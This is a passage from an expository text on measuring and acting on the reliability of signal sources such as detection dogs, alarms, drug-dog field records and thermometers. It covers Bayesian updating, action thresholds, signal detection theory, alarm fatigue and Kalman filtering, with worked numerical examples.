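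Other results may look much better because the controls were healthy. *Transcutaneous canine breast cancer detection in Tunisia* compared 100 patients with 100 healthy volunteers and reported that one dog had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 81%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. The researchers also particularly sought patients with advanced disease because they expected larger tumours to be easier to smell.

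Benign lesions aren't always the right controls, though. KDOG planned to use its dogs before mammography, when most of the women they screened would have no lesion. The dogs might give far fewer false alarms among those women than the trial's 73%, but the trial included none of them. It does show that the dogs didn't help decide which suspicious lesions were cancer.

### The same source in another setting

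A source can do worse when something else changes, even if the targets and controls stay the same. Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018), in *You Are Not My Handler!*, tested nine dogs that one woman had trained for three months to find tiger droppings. Each dog worked through 144 samples with her and 144 with a second woman of similar build and experience, whom it had just met. The dogs found significantly fewer targets with the stranger and spent more of their time distracted.

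Three of them found no targets at all for her, yet their specificity was 98.4%, 100% and 99.2%. A tester who looked only at false alarms would have rated these three as excellent when they had stopped working. None of the nine was a professional detection dog, and working dogs may cope better with a change of handler. Even so, anyone who buys a trained dog should be wary of relying on figures from tests with its trainer.

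Mallikarjun and colleagues moved their three dogs from the laboratory to fields, where the dogs searched for buried jars. The dogs found 8 of the 11 positive samples they encountered, raising sensitivity from 40% to 73%, but they also gave false alerts on 14 of 78 negative samples, which more than doubled the false-alarm rate to 18%. An alert was therefore slightly weaker evidence than before, with a likelihood ratio of 4.1 instead of 5.2. The dogs had had more practice by then, especially with early-stage infections, and the researchers attribute the extra false alarms to unfamiliar ground. With so few samples, either change could also be partly due to chance.

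The handlers also said whether they believed each alert. They accepted all 8 correct ones and 8 of the 14 false ones. Counting only the accepted alerts lowers the false-alarm rate to about 10% and raises the likelihood ratio to about 7. The dog alone and the dog with its handler are different sources, so a receiver should know which one a published figure describes.

A source's reliability can also depend on its distance from the target. In *Range of detection and naturalistic search performance for spotted lanternfly egg masses*, Dickinson, Nita and colleagues (2026) tested pet dogs that had learned to find the eggs of an insect that damages American vineyards. In an earlier study, such dogs had found 82% of targets in an odour-recognition test and 61% in a field evaluation. This time, handlers walked the dogs along a straight line, with eggs hidden at measured distances to either side.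 The dogs found 52% of the eggs within 5 metres of the line, 28% of those between 5 and 10 metres, 6% of those between 10 and 15 metres, and none farther away. If a dog finds nothing, that is some evidence that the nearest vines are free of eggs, but almost no evidence about vines 12 metres away.

### Which class of cases fixes the rate?

Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) raised as an objection to the reliabilist view of justified belief. In their example, Smith looks out of her window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is one nearby. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, describes the process she used in two ways. One is forming a belief about a maple from a very specific image on the retina, which seems highly reliable. The other is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction,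 which seems very unreliable. Both descriptions are true, since a window is a solid obstruction. Any event belongs to countless types with different success rates, and a reliabilist needs a principled way to choose one. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism.

A receiver faces the same choice whenever a dog gives an alert. In the deer study, a dog called Jari found all 3 of the positive samples he met in the field, and the other two dogs together found 5 of 8. If Jari alerts tomorrow, the receiver could estimate his sensitivity at 100% from his own record or at 73% from all three dogs' records. Jari's own record is more relevant, but 3 out of 3 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%. Combining the records adds data from dogs that may not be much like him.

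The receiver only has to predict the next case, and can find out which classes predict well. This is easier than the reliabilist's problem of saying which class determines whether Smith is justified. It makes sense to split a class when some feature is known to change the rate, such as an unfamiliar handler or a different kind of control, and to use data from the broader class when the narrow one has too few cases.

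The Beta distribution provides a simple way to borrow. It describes the receiver's uncertainty about a rate p with two numbers, a and b, which act like counts of hits and misses. The probability density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and the average estimate of the rate is a ÷ (a + b). If the source then scores h hits and m misses, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p^h × (1 − p)^m. The result is another Beta distribution, with a + h in place of a and b + m in place of b. Updating is just a matter of adding the new counts to the old ones.

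For Jari, a receiver might count the other dogs' 5 hits and 3 misses at half weight, because they are different dogs. That gives a starting point of a = 2.5 and b = 1.5. Adding Jari's own 3 hits raises a to 5.5, for an estimate of 5.5 ÷ 7, or 79%. The half weight is a judgement about how similar the dogs are, and it matters less as Jari completes more trials.

The estimate from the fifty clean blanks depends heavily on the starting values of a and b. A common choice, a = b = 1, treats every false-alarm rate as equally likely beforehand. It gives an average rate of 1 ÷ 52, or 1.9%, and a likelihood ratio of 47. Another common choice, a = b = 0.5, gives a ratio of about 92. Because these two reasonable choices give ratios that differ by a factor of two, the cautious figure of 15 is safer where a mistaken alert would have serious consequences.

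### Following a source that changes

A validation measures the source as it was on the day of the test. Thor, the first KDOG dog, reached a 100% detection rate in February 2017, but then his motivation faded and he became a family pet. Milou, a springer spaniel, also began well, but he learned to read people's reactions and adjust his answers to them, so the team left him out of the clinical trial. Nykios died in 2020. By early 2021 the project was training three other dogs, and the pilot's 90.3% did not apply to them.

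Some changes are harder to see. Kokocińska-Kusiak and colleagues report that a dog's sense of smell can decline with age, that dogs search less well in the heat, and that steroids and the antibiotic metronidazole can dull detection. The target can also change. In *Dogs’ Detection of Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 by Non-Working Dogs*, average sensitivity was 71.4% for samples from the Delta variant of the Covid virus and 54.9% in a pilot with the later Omicron variant.

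A receiver can allow for drift by treating old trials as it treated the other dogs' trials for Jari, as evidence about a similar but not identical source. Before adding each month's results, it multiplies all the earlier counts by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that a source faces 20 known targets every month. It finds 18 in the first month, and then something goes wrong and it finds only 12 in each month after that. Starting from a = b = 1 and halving the weight of older trials every month, the estimates of its sensitivity are:

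| Month | Targets found | Estimate with all trials equal | Estimate with older trials discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 12 of 20 | 74% | 69% |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 69% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 of 20 | 67% | 61% |

The discounted estimate gets close to the new rate of 60% much sooner, but it never becomes very precise. With a factor of one half, the record never counts for more than 40 trials, which leaves an uncertainty of seven or eight percentage points however long the testing goes on. A factor closer to 1 gives a steadier estimate that reacts more slowly. The receiver can choose between factors by checking which one would have best predicted each month's results from the months before.

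These measurements require cases with known answers, and ordinary work provides a biased sample of them. People usually follow up alerts and ignore silences, as APOPO's technicians did. Such records show how many alerts were right but can't reveal a fall in sensitivity, because nobody sees the targets that the source missed. The receiver can fix this by slipping known targets and blanks into the routine work, or by checking a random sample of the silences. After an obvious change, such as a new handler or a software update, it is better to validate the source again than to wait for the change to show up in the monthly average.

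### Why a source's own readings can't certify it

Independent checks are a nuisance, and it is tempting to avoid them by using a source's own readings to confirm its accuracy. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described this in 2000 with the story of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge but has never looked into whether it works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on this occasion. She repeats this many times without ever checking the tank itself, and concludes from the flawless record that the gauge is reliable.

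The procedure is worthless, since it would give a broken gauge the same perfect record. Yet if the gauge works, every step seems to meet the reliabilist's standard, because her eyesight, the gauge and generalising from a long record are all reliable. Vogel called this bootstrapping and took it to refute reliabilism.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is much wider, affecting any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable. They could then use that knowledge to conclude that the source is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* discusses his example of coloured cards: someone notes that a card looks red, concludes that it is red, repeats this with other cards, and then infers that her colour vision is reliable.

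The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that requiring people to know a source is reliable before they learn anything from it leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle. To find out whether a source is reliable, they must know that some of its outputs are true. For that they need another source, whose reliability they must establish first, and so on until they run out of sources. William Alston accepted that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on it somewhere. He thought a circular argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable, but admitted that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing.

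Other philosophers have tried to show that bootstrapping breaks the reliabilist's own rules. Briesen defends the reply that bootstrapping is an unreliable process, because it approves every gauge people apply it to, good or bad. Vogel objected that this depends on choosing the right description of what Roxanne did, which is the generality problem again. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to solve that problem anyway. Jonathan Weisberg located the fault in the final generalisation. Under his "No Feedback" rule, roughly, conclusions drawn from some premises can't give a further claim more support than the premises alone give it. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a blanket ban goes too far and more modest restrictions are enough.

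*The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor, 2026) derives Weisberg's rule from ordinary Bayesian updating, which seems the most useful answer for a receiver. Roxanne has observed only a series of readings, so her confidence in the gauge should be whatever those readings support. Her beliefs about the tank can't add anything, because she got them from the readings.

A small example shows why the readings alone are such weak evidence that the gauge works. Suppose that the tank is equally likely to be full or empty on any day, and that the gauge either works perfectly or reads "full" and "empty" at random. Either kind of gauge reads "full" half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and Roxanne can't learn whether hers works even from a hundred readings. If she also checks the tank with a dipstick, a working gauge will always agree with it and a random one will agree half the time, so each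 agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten agreements in a row multiply the odds that the gauge works by 1,024, which would raise her confidence that it works from 50% to 99.9%.

A source's readings can be evidence of its reliability when the receiver knows independently how they should behave. If the petrol gauge still shows "full" after 500 miles, Roxanne has good reason to doubt it, because she knows that driving uses petrol. If it falls steadily as she drives, that is modest evidence that it works. In both cases the evidence comes from comparing the gauge with the mileage.

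The sceptical puzzle remains open for perception as a whole, but someone testing a fuel gauge can set it aside and trust their eyes and a dipstick. The practical danger is checking a source against itself without noticing. In the lanternfly test, for example, handlers could reward their dogs whenever they believed an alert was right. On a real search with no known targets, a handler's main reason for believing an alert may be the dog's own behaviour. Rewarding a false alert then teaches the dog to repeat it, while the handler's record of "correct" alerts keeps growing.

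## Acting on a single signal: thresholds, false alarms and second checks

Once a receiver has measured how reliable a source is, it can estimate the probability that an alert is correct. Whether it should act depends on that probability and on how harmful it would be to act on a false alarm or ignore a real problem.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a target after the signal. Acting when there is no target is a false alarm, with cost F. Failing to act when there is one is a miss, with cost M. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

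p > F ÷ (F + M)

The probability at which the receiver should act depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the receiver should act at any probability above 10%.

The loss from a false alarm or a miss is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one. In the earlier evacuation example, leaving the building meant a loss of 20 whether or not the hazard was real, and staying meant a loss of 100 if it was. The loss is therefore 20 for a false alarm and 100 − 20 = 80 for a miss, which makes the threshold 20/(20 + 80) = 20%. So the receiver left after an alarm, when the probability of a hazard was 77%, and stayed after silence, when it was 9%.

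The same alert can justify one response and not another. An alert from APOPO's rats raises the probability of tuberculosis from about 6% to 19%. Suppose that leaving a case untreated is 100 units worse than treating it, that re-examining a sample takes technician time worth 10 units, and that six months of needless drugs does 50 units of harm. If the microscope finds every case, re-examining a sample that has tuberculosis gains 100 units minus 10 for the technician's time, or 90. Re-examination is therefore justified above a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. Starting treatment at once is justified only above 50 ÷ (50 + 100), or 33%. At 19%, the technician should re-examine the sample and the clinic should hold off on the drugs.

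### The source has a threshold too

Most narrow sources apply a threshold before the receiver gets anything. A smoke detector measures particles in the air continuously but sounds only above a set level. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and human perception, describes this step. Each case gives the source some amount of evidence, such as the strength of a smell. Targets produce more evidence on average than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap. The source gives an alert when the evidence passes a cut-off called the criterion. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the source separates targets from non-targets. Lowering the criterion catches more targets and causes more false alarms, but doesn't change d′.

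The best criterion follows from the action threshold. If b is the base rate, an alert is worth giving for evidence x when

P(x | target) ÷ P(x | no target) > (F ÷ M) × (1 − b) ÷ b

So the evidence has to be stronger when targets are rare or false alarms are expensive. For a source with a d′ of 2, and bell curves of equal width, the best settings are:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
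|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 99 times a false alarm | 99.95% | 90% |

All four rows describe the same detector. A buyer who saw only the second row might think it misses almost everything, and one who saw only the last might think it raises too many false alarms to be useful.

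Whoever builds or trains a source sets its criterion for alerting, deliberately or not, and may have weighed misses against false alarms differently than the receiver would. A smoke detector manufacturer could face a lawsuit over a missed fire but loses little when a false alarm wakes a family. A dog that gets a treat for every find, and loses only a few seconds for a false alert, has an incentive to alert readily. A receiver who treats every alert as a reason to act adopts that weighting without having chosen it. It is better to calculate the posterior probability from the prior and the source's measured sensitivity and specificity, then apply one's own threshold for acting.

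### What a yes-or-no answer throws away

That correction only goes so far, because the receiver of a bare alert can't tell whether the evidence was overwhelming or barely passed the criterion. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint where 30 bags in every 100 held a forbidden item. One version of the automated aid said only "Danger" or "Safe". Another used four messages. For an aid that was right 80% of the time, the expected counts per 100 bags were:

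| Aid | Message | Bags | With a forbidden item | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Danger | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| Yes or no | Safe | 62 | 6 | 10% |
| Graded | Danger | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Graded | Warning | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Graded | Safe | 42 | 2 | 5% |

Suppose that missing an item is six times as bad as opening a harmless bag, which puts the threshold for opening a bag at a 1 in 7 chance, or 14%, that it contains an item. A screener who follows the yes-or-no aid does best by opening the 38 "Danger" bags, which results in 14 needless searches and 6 misses. Counting each miss as six needless searches, the total is 14 + 36 = 50. With the graded aid, the screener also opens the "Possible safe" bags, and the total falls to 30 + 12 = 42. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a screener with the graded aid would open only the bags with the 22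 strongest alerts and make 18 mistakes, compared with 20 using the yes-or-no aid. The graded aid is better in both cases because the screener can move the cut-off.

People don't reliably get this benefit. In Zhou's experiment, students who could also see the X-ray images did about equally well with either kind of message when the aid was 70% or 80% reliable. At 90%, they did worse with the graded messages, and worse than the aid would have done alone. There were only six students at each level, so this pattern may not hold up. But *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* also found that people made poor use of an aid that gave an estimate of certainty with its verdict. Even with a very good aid (a d′ of 3), their performance was close to that of the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled for combining its advice with their own judgement. A graded signal should be easier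 to use for a program that multiplies odds.

An animal trained to sit or to freeze gives a yes-or-no answer, and individual animals seem to have different criteria for giving it. Bistre Dabbah, Mendl and colleagues tested dogs at the British charity Medical Detection Dogs for *An exploratory study of associations between judgement bias, demographic and behavioural characteristics* (2025). Each dog learned that a bowl at one end of a screen held food and a bowl at the other end was empty. The researchers then put an empty bowl in between and timed the dog's approach. They called dogs that approached quickly optimistic and dogs that approached slowly pessimistic.

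Among 25 dogs with detection scores, the more pessimistic ones had higher specificity. If the dogs differed only in how readily they alerted, the optimists should have had higher sensitivity. The researchers expected this but found no such link. Either the pessimists were better at telling smells apart, or 25 dogs were too few to show a link between optimism and sensitivity. Scientific American's headline, *Pessimistic Dogs Are Better at Smelling Cancer*, is therefore too strong, especially as the dogs were working on eight different scents. Trainers gave the optimistic dogs higher ratings for overall ability, so a charity that selected dogs on those ratings might end up with more false alarms than it wanted.

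One way to recover the lost information is to skip the trained alert. Scientific American describes Dognosis, a start-up in Bengaluru that films dogs as they sniff used face masks for signs of cancer, then uses software to score how confidently each dog moves afterwards. Akash Kulgod, a co-founder, says that teaching a dog to sit or bark takes extra time and can lead to dogs "lying" for treats. In a pilot with 200 samples, the dogs detected 96% of the cancers. The magazine doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which readers would need to work out how likely an alert was to be correct. Still, the idea seems sound. The handlers in the deer-disease trial did something similar by eye when they judged which alerts to believe.

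### What false alarms do to people

After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly even to real alerts, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An ideal receiver would only update its estimate of the source. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it doesn't. Frequent false alarms mostly reduce compliance, while frequent misses mostly reduce reliance. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch every hazard may therefore lead operators to stop responding.

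In hospitals, the number of alarms adds to the problem, and staff call the result alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues reported in 2014 that monitors in five intensive care units at one American hospital produced more than 2.5 million alarms in a month. Of the heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false.

Ignoring every alarm is sometimes the right policy. If 5% of alarms are real and the action threshold is 20%, the receiver should ignore them all or, preferably, get a better alarm. But James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most of their participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. When alarms are indistinguishable, the receiver should instead respond to all of them or to none. Suppose 25 in 100 such alarms are real, and responding to a false alarm is as bad as missing a real one. Ignoring all of them gives 25 mistakes, while responding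 to a random 25 gives about 38 (19 false alarms and 19 misses).

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and estimated that an aid, such as an alarm, is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. By Good's theorem, free evidence can't lower a receiver's expected utility, so any harm must come from how people use the aid or from the attention it takes, and both happen. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid below about 75% reliability when they would do better to ignore it.

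Later work makes the 70% figure look less certain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, people monitored a system while doing other work. Their alarms were right between 69% and 94% of the time and erred by missing problems. Every group monitored better than people with no alarm, but the group with the least reliable alarm had to give monitoring more attention and did worse on a concurrent task.

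Percentage correct is also a flawed measure, because it depends heavily on how many easy non-targets the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues found this problem with the Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It scored above the whole confidence interval for the crossover when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored, and below the whole interval when they left those pairs out. They also found no reliable cut-off in sensitivity, false-alarm rate or the share of alerts that were correct. A designer would do better to compare people's performance with and without the particular alarm, including on their other tasks.

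### Drug dogs in the field

Police drug dogs have produced some of the largest field records of any narrow source. NSW Police Force's *Statistics for searches, detections and admissions following drug dog indications* covers New South Wales from mid-2011 to mid-2019. Officers searched people 100,047 times after a dog's alert. They found drugs in 33% of searches. In another 55% they found none, but the person admitted to recent drug use or possession. The remaining 12% produced neither drugs nor an admission.

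Whether the dogs were right 33% or 88% of the time depends on what they are meant to detect. A dog responds to an odour, which can linger on clothes or in a car after the drug has gone, so many of the apparent false alarms may be correct if the target is the smell of drugs. But an officer searches someone to find drugs that are there now, so 33% is the relevant figure for a search, however good the dog's nose is.

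Even the 88% is hard to interpret, because police have no matching figures for the people the dogs passed by. If most of a festival crowd would admit to recent contact with drugs, picking people at random would also produce a high percentage. The records also don't include the drugs that the dogs missed, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

Another release of police data shows a lower success rate of 25%. InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) reports that nearly 71,000 of more than 94,000 searches between 2013 and June 2023 found nothing. That leaves about 23,000 finds in ten years, whereas the earlier release lists about 24,000 in six of those years. The two releases must have counted finds differently, so the true rate is uncertain by several percentage points.

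A one-in-three chance of finding drugs may justify a few questions without justifying a strip search. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) quotes the force's own procedures, under which an indication alone is not reasonable grounds for a search and officers must first ask questions and observe the person's demeanour. But according to AAP's *False drug dog signs driving obscenely high searches*, a watchdog's audit of music festivals found that some officers appeared to have strip-searched people on the dog's indication alone.

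A false alarm here harms someone who had no part in setting the threshold. Redfern Legal Centre, which campaigns against these searches, recounts the case of Raya Meredith. A dog sniffed in her direction at a festival and walked on, but officers stopped her anyway, made her undress completely and found nothing.

Between 2014 and 2023, 40% of the 6,716 strip searches that followed a dog's indication found drugs. NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), a minister's written answer, reports finds in 217 of 355 such searches in 2024 and 132 of 213 in 2025, or about 61% overall. The success rate depends on both the dog's accuracy and the officer's choice of which indications to follow up, so it could have risen without the dogs improving. Police were carrying out far fewer of these searches and may have become more selective.

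American courts have had to decide which records count as evidence that a drug dog is reliable. In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, walked his dog Aldo around Clayton Harris's truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. At a later stop Aldo alerted on the same truck, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's Supreme Court held that the state must produce the dog's field record, including alerts that led to nothing, but Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests.

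The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Florida v. Harris* (2013; reproduced by FindLaw). The Court preferred certification and training records to field records because testers know where the drugs are. In the field, a dog's misses go unnoticed, and an apparent false alarm may be a response to residual odour or to drugs the officer failed to find. A court can therefore presume that a certified dog's alert justifies a search. The defendant may still challenge the quality of the tests or the circumstances of the alert, and field history may sometimes be relevant.

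The Court was right that controlled tests are the better measure of a dog's nose. But the legal standard for a search is a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. This is a posterior probability, which depends on the base rate, and certification can't supply that. The field record comes much closer to measuring this probability, but Ensminger and Papet (2011) had already pointed out in *Cueing and Probable Cause* that when a search finds nothing, it can be impossible to tell whether the dog smelled a residue, followed its handler's cues or made a mistake.

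The Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (2026) describes both the certification standard and the field record of a drug dog called Payk. To keep his certificate, Payk had to find every sample and give no false alerts. In the fifteen days of field reports before the court, he alerted on seven vehicles, and searches of three of them found drugs or related evidence. His handler offered an explanation for each of the other four alerts. In one case, the driver had said that a brother who used the car smoked marijuana. The court upheld the disputed search.

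Payk's perfect certificate and 43% success rate can be reconciled without residual odour. Suppose that he detects 95% of targets and gives false alarms on 5% of clean cars, error rates that a short test could easily fail to reveal. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 19, so if 4% of the cars he sniffs contain drugs, an alert raises the probability to 44%. Seven alerts are also too few to settle much, since 3 successes out of 7 are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 10% to 82%. The handler's explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because he looked for them only after an alert and might have found similar stories behind cars that Payk ignored.

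If we take the 43% at face value, a search is worthwhile under the action rule only if a needless search does less than about three quarters as much harm as letting the drugs go. The court made that judgement implicitly. Courts decline to put a number on "fair probability", so they never discuss the trade-off.

### When a second check is worth buying

Sometimes it makes sense to act on a signal first and check it afterwards. According to ZME Science, the waterworks in Poznań, Poland, keeps eight mussels with sensors glued to their shells. The mussels close when the water quality drops too far, and computers connected to the sensors can then shut off the supply. The waterworks also uses chemical instruments, which measure contamination precisely, while the mussels respond to many kinds of toxicity at once. A low threshold and an automatic response are reasonable here because a needless shutdown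 is a nuisance that engineers can reverse, whereas a miss could poison many people. Technicians can investigate while the water is off.

When the response is expensive or hard to undo, the receiver may prefer to check before acting. The value of a check is the expected saving from the decisions that it changes:

value = sum over results r of P(r) × (cost of the current plan given r − cost of the best action given r)

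If the current plan would still be best after every possible result, each term is zero and the check has no value, however much it would change the receiver's confidence.

In the building example, the alarm has raised the probability of a hazard to 77%, and the threshold for leaving is 20%. The receiver could consult a second detector of the same quality, with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the two detectors' errors are independent and the second one is silent, the probability falls to 43%. That is still above 20%, so the receiver should evacuate whatever the second detector does, and gains nothing by consulting it.

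If a detector had 98% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, its silence would lower the probability to about 7%, low enough for the receiver to stay. The detector would be silent in about 22% of cases like this one. In those cases, the receiver would face an expected loss of about 7 instead of a loss of 20, so the check is worth about 0.22 × 13, or 2.8 units.

The downside of testing includes any harm from delay. If waiting for the result would add 5 units of harm when the hazard is real, the expected harm from waiting is 0.77 × 5, or about 3.9 units, and the receiver should leave at once. If waiting is harmless and the test has a downside of 1 unit, the receiver should run it.

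The questions that police in New South Wales must ask after a dog's indication are a second check of this kind. They take little effort, but they are useful only if some answers would lead the officer to let the person go. Police could check whether this happens by recording how often questioning after an indication ends without a search.

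## Merging measurements from sensors of different quality

Two thermometers in the same room almost always differ slightly, so the receiver has to combine their readings into one. A weighted average is usually better than a plain average or the better thermometer's reading alone.

### The best weights

Suppose that both thermometers are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and that an error in one says nothing about the error in the other. (Sensors that go wrong together need separate treatment.) A sensor's variance is its average squared error, and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of an error. Let G be the variance of the good thermometer and C the variance of the crude one. If the crude thermometer gets a weight of w and the good one gets the rest, the merged reading has a variance of

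V = (1 − w)² × G + w² × C

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 − w) × G = w × C, so the best weight for the crude thermometer is

w = G ÷ (G + C)

The good thermometer's weight is C ÷ (G + C). Each weight is proportional to one divided by that sensor's variance, so statisticians call the rule inverse-variance weighting. Putting the best weight back into the formula for V gives

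1 ÷ V = 1 ÷ G + 1 ÷ C

Precision is one divided by the variance, and the precisions of independent sensors add up. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) extend the sum to the receiver's prior estimate, which they treat as one more measurement with its own variance.

If the standard deviations are 1 degree and 2 degrees, the variances are 1 and 4. The weights are 0.8 for the good thermometer and 0.2 for the crude one, so readings of 20.0 and 21.5 merge into 20.3. The merged variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, a fifth lower than that of the good thermometer alone, even though the crude thermometer's errors are typically twice as large. A plain average would have a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the good thermometer alone. Four of these crude thermometers have the same total precision as one good one.

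The gain is an average over many readings and is easy to miss in any one of them. *Do we always need a filter?* (2014) examines a case with the same four-to-one ratio of variances and finds that the merged estimate is closer to the truth than the cruder source's about 73% of the time. It is closer than the good thermometer's reading only about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the receiver would have done better to ignore the crude thermometer, but it cannot tell which cases those are.

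### When the receiver is wrong about a sensor

Now suppose that the crude thermometer really has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, while the receiver still believes 2 and keeps the same weights. The merged variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 25 = 1.64, so the receiver would do better to throw the crude thermometer away. A receiver who knew the true figure would do better still by reducing its weight to about 0.04:

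| True standard deviation of the crude thermometer | Best weight | Variance with the best weight | Variance with a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.64 |

Even a very poor thermometer does no harm when it is given the best weight. The harm in the last column comes entirely from the receiver misjudging the thermometer's quality, as happened with the hazard detector whose sensitivity had fallen.

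The merged variance is a parabola in w. It equals G when w is zero, falls to its minimum at the best weight, and returns to G at twice the best weight. An unbiased, independent sensor therefore helps even if the receiver misjudges its errors, as long as it gets less than twice the best weight. Giving it too little weight only loses some of the benefit. If the crude thermometer's standard deviation is 2 but the receiver believes it is 5, the merged variance is 0.93, which is still better than 1. A receiver who is unsure about a sensor should therefore lean towards overestimating its errors.

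This mistake is easy to make when sensors report their own accuracy. If the crude thermometer's label lists a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees when the true value is 5, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the merged variance rises to about 16. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) describes this as the over-confidence problem, in which an overconfident estimate dominates the result. The formula doesn't reveal the error because it calculates the merged variance without using the readings. It would give a variance of 0.2 whether the thermometers differed by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees.

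Bias is a separate problem. If the crude thermometer has a standard deviation of 2 but always reads 3 degrees too high, the merged reading will be 0.6 degrees too high on average, and its average squared error will be 0.8 + 0.36 = 1.16. Taking more readings from the same pair won't remove the 0.6-degree error. If the bias is known, the receiver can subtract it. If not, Gammelli and colleagues recommend estimating it as another unknown along with the temperature. This works only if something else in the system shows what the reading should have been.

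A persistent error of this kind helped to destroy Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray satellite. After Hitomi turned towards a new target in March 2016, its gyroscope-based sensor wrongly indicated that it was still rotating, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* The control system acted to counter this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite turning. Further failures made it spin until it broke apart.

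### The Kalman filter

Many quantities change between readings, so the receiver can't just average today's reading with yesterday's. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, first predicts the current value from the old estimate. It then merges that prediction with the new reading by inverse-variance weighting, as if the prediction had come from another sensor.

Take a robot driving down a corridor. Its last estimate put it 10 metres from the door, with a variance of 3. It has just driven forward, and its motors should have taken it 2 metres, with a variance of 1 for slipping wheels and uneven floor. A laser rangefinder, also with a variance of 1, now reads 13 metres. One cycle of the filter has four steps:

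| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 + 2, with variance 3 + 1 | 12 m, variance 4 |
| Surprise | 13 − 12 | 1 m |
| Gain | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) | 0.8 |
| Update | 12 + 0.8 × 1, with variance (1 − 0.8) × 4 | 12.8 m, variance 0.8 |

The prediction is less certain than the old estimate because the movement adds error. The surprise, or innovation, is the gap between the reading and the prediction. The estimate moves by a share of that gap called the gain, which equals the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the sensor's variances. The numbers are the same as in the thermometer example, with the rangefinder in place of the good thermometer and the prediction in place of the crude one.

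The updated estimate becomes the starting point for the next cycle. If the robot keeps driving in the same way, the prediction improves and the gain falls to 0.64 on that cycle, eventually settling at about 0.62. If the rangefinder drops out for a while, the prediction's variance grows by 1 with every move, so the first reading after the gap gets a larger weight. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that combines satellite positioning with wheel sensors. The robot relies on the wheel sensors between tall buildings, where the satellite signal is poor, and uses satellite fixes to correct the drift that builds up in the meantime.

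No other method has a smaller average squared error than a Kalman filter if the movement and the sensors are linear (roughly, if doubling a cause doubles its effect), the errors follow bell curves, and the receiver puts in the right variances. People tend to forget that the receiver's own prediction can be wrong and needs a variance too.

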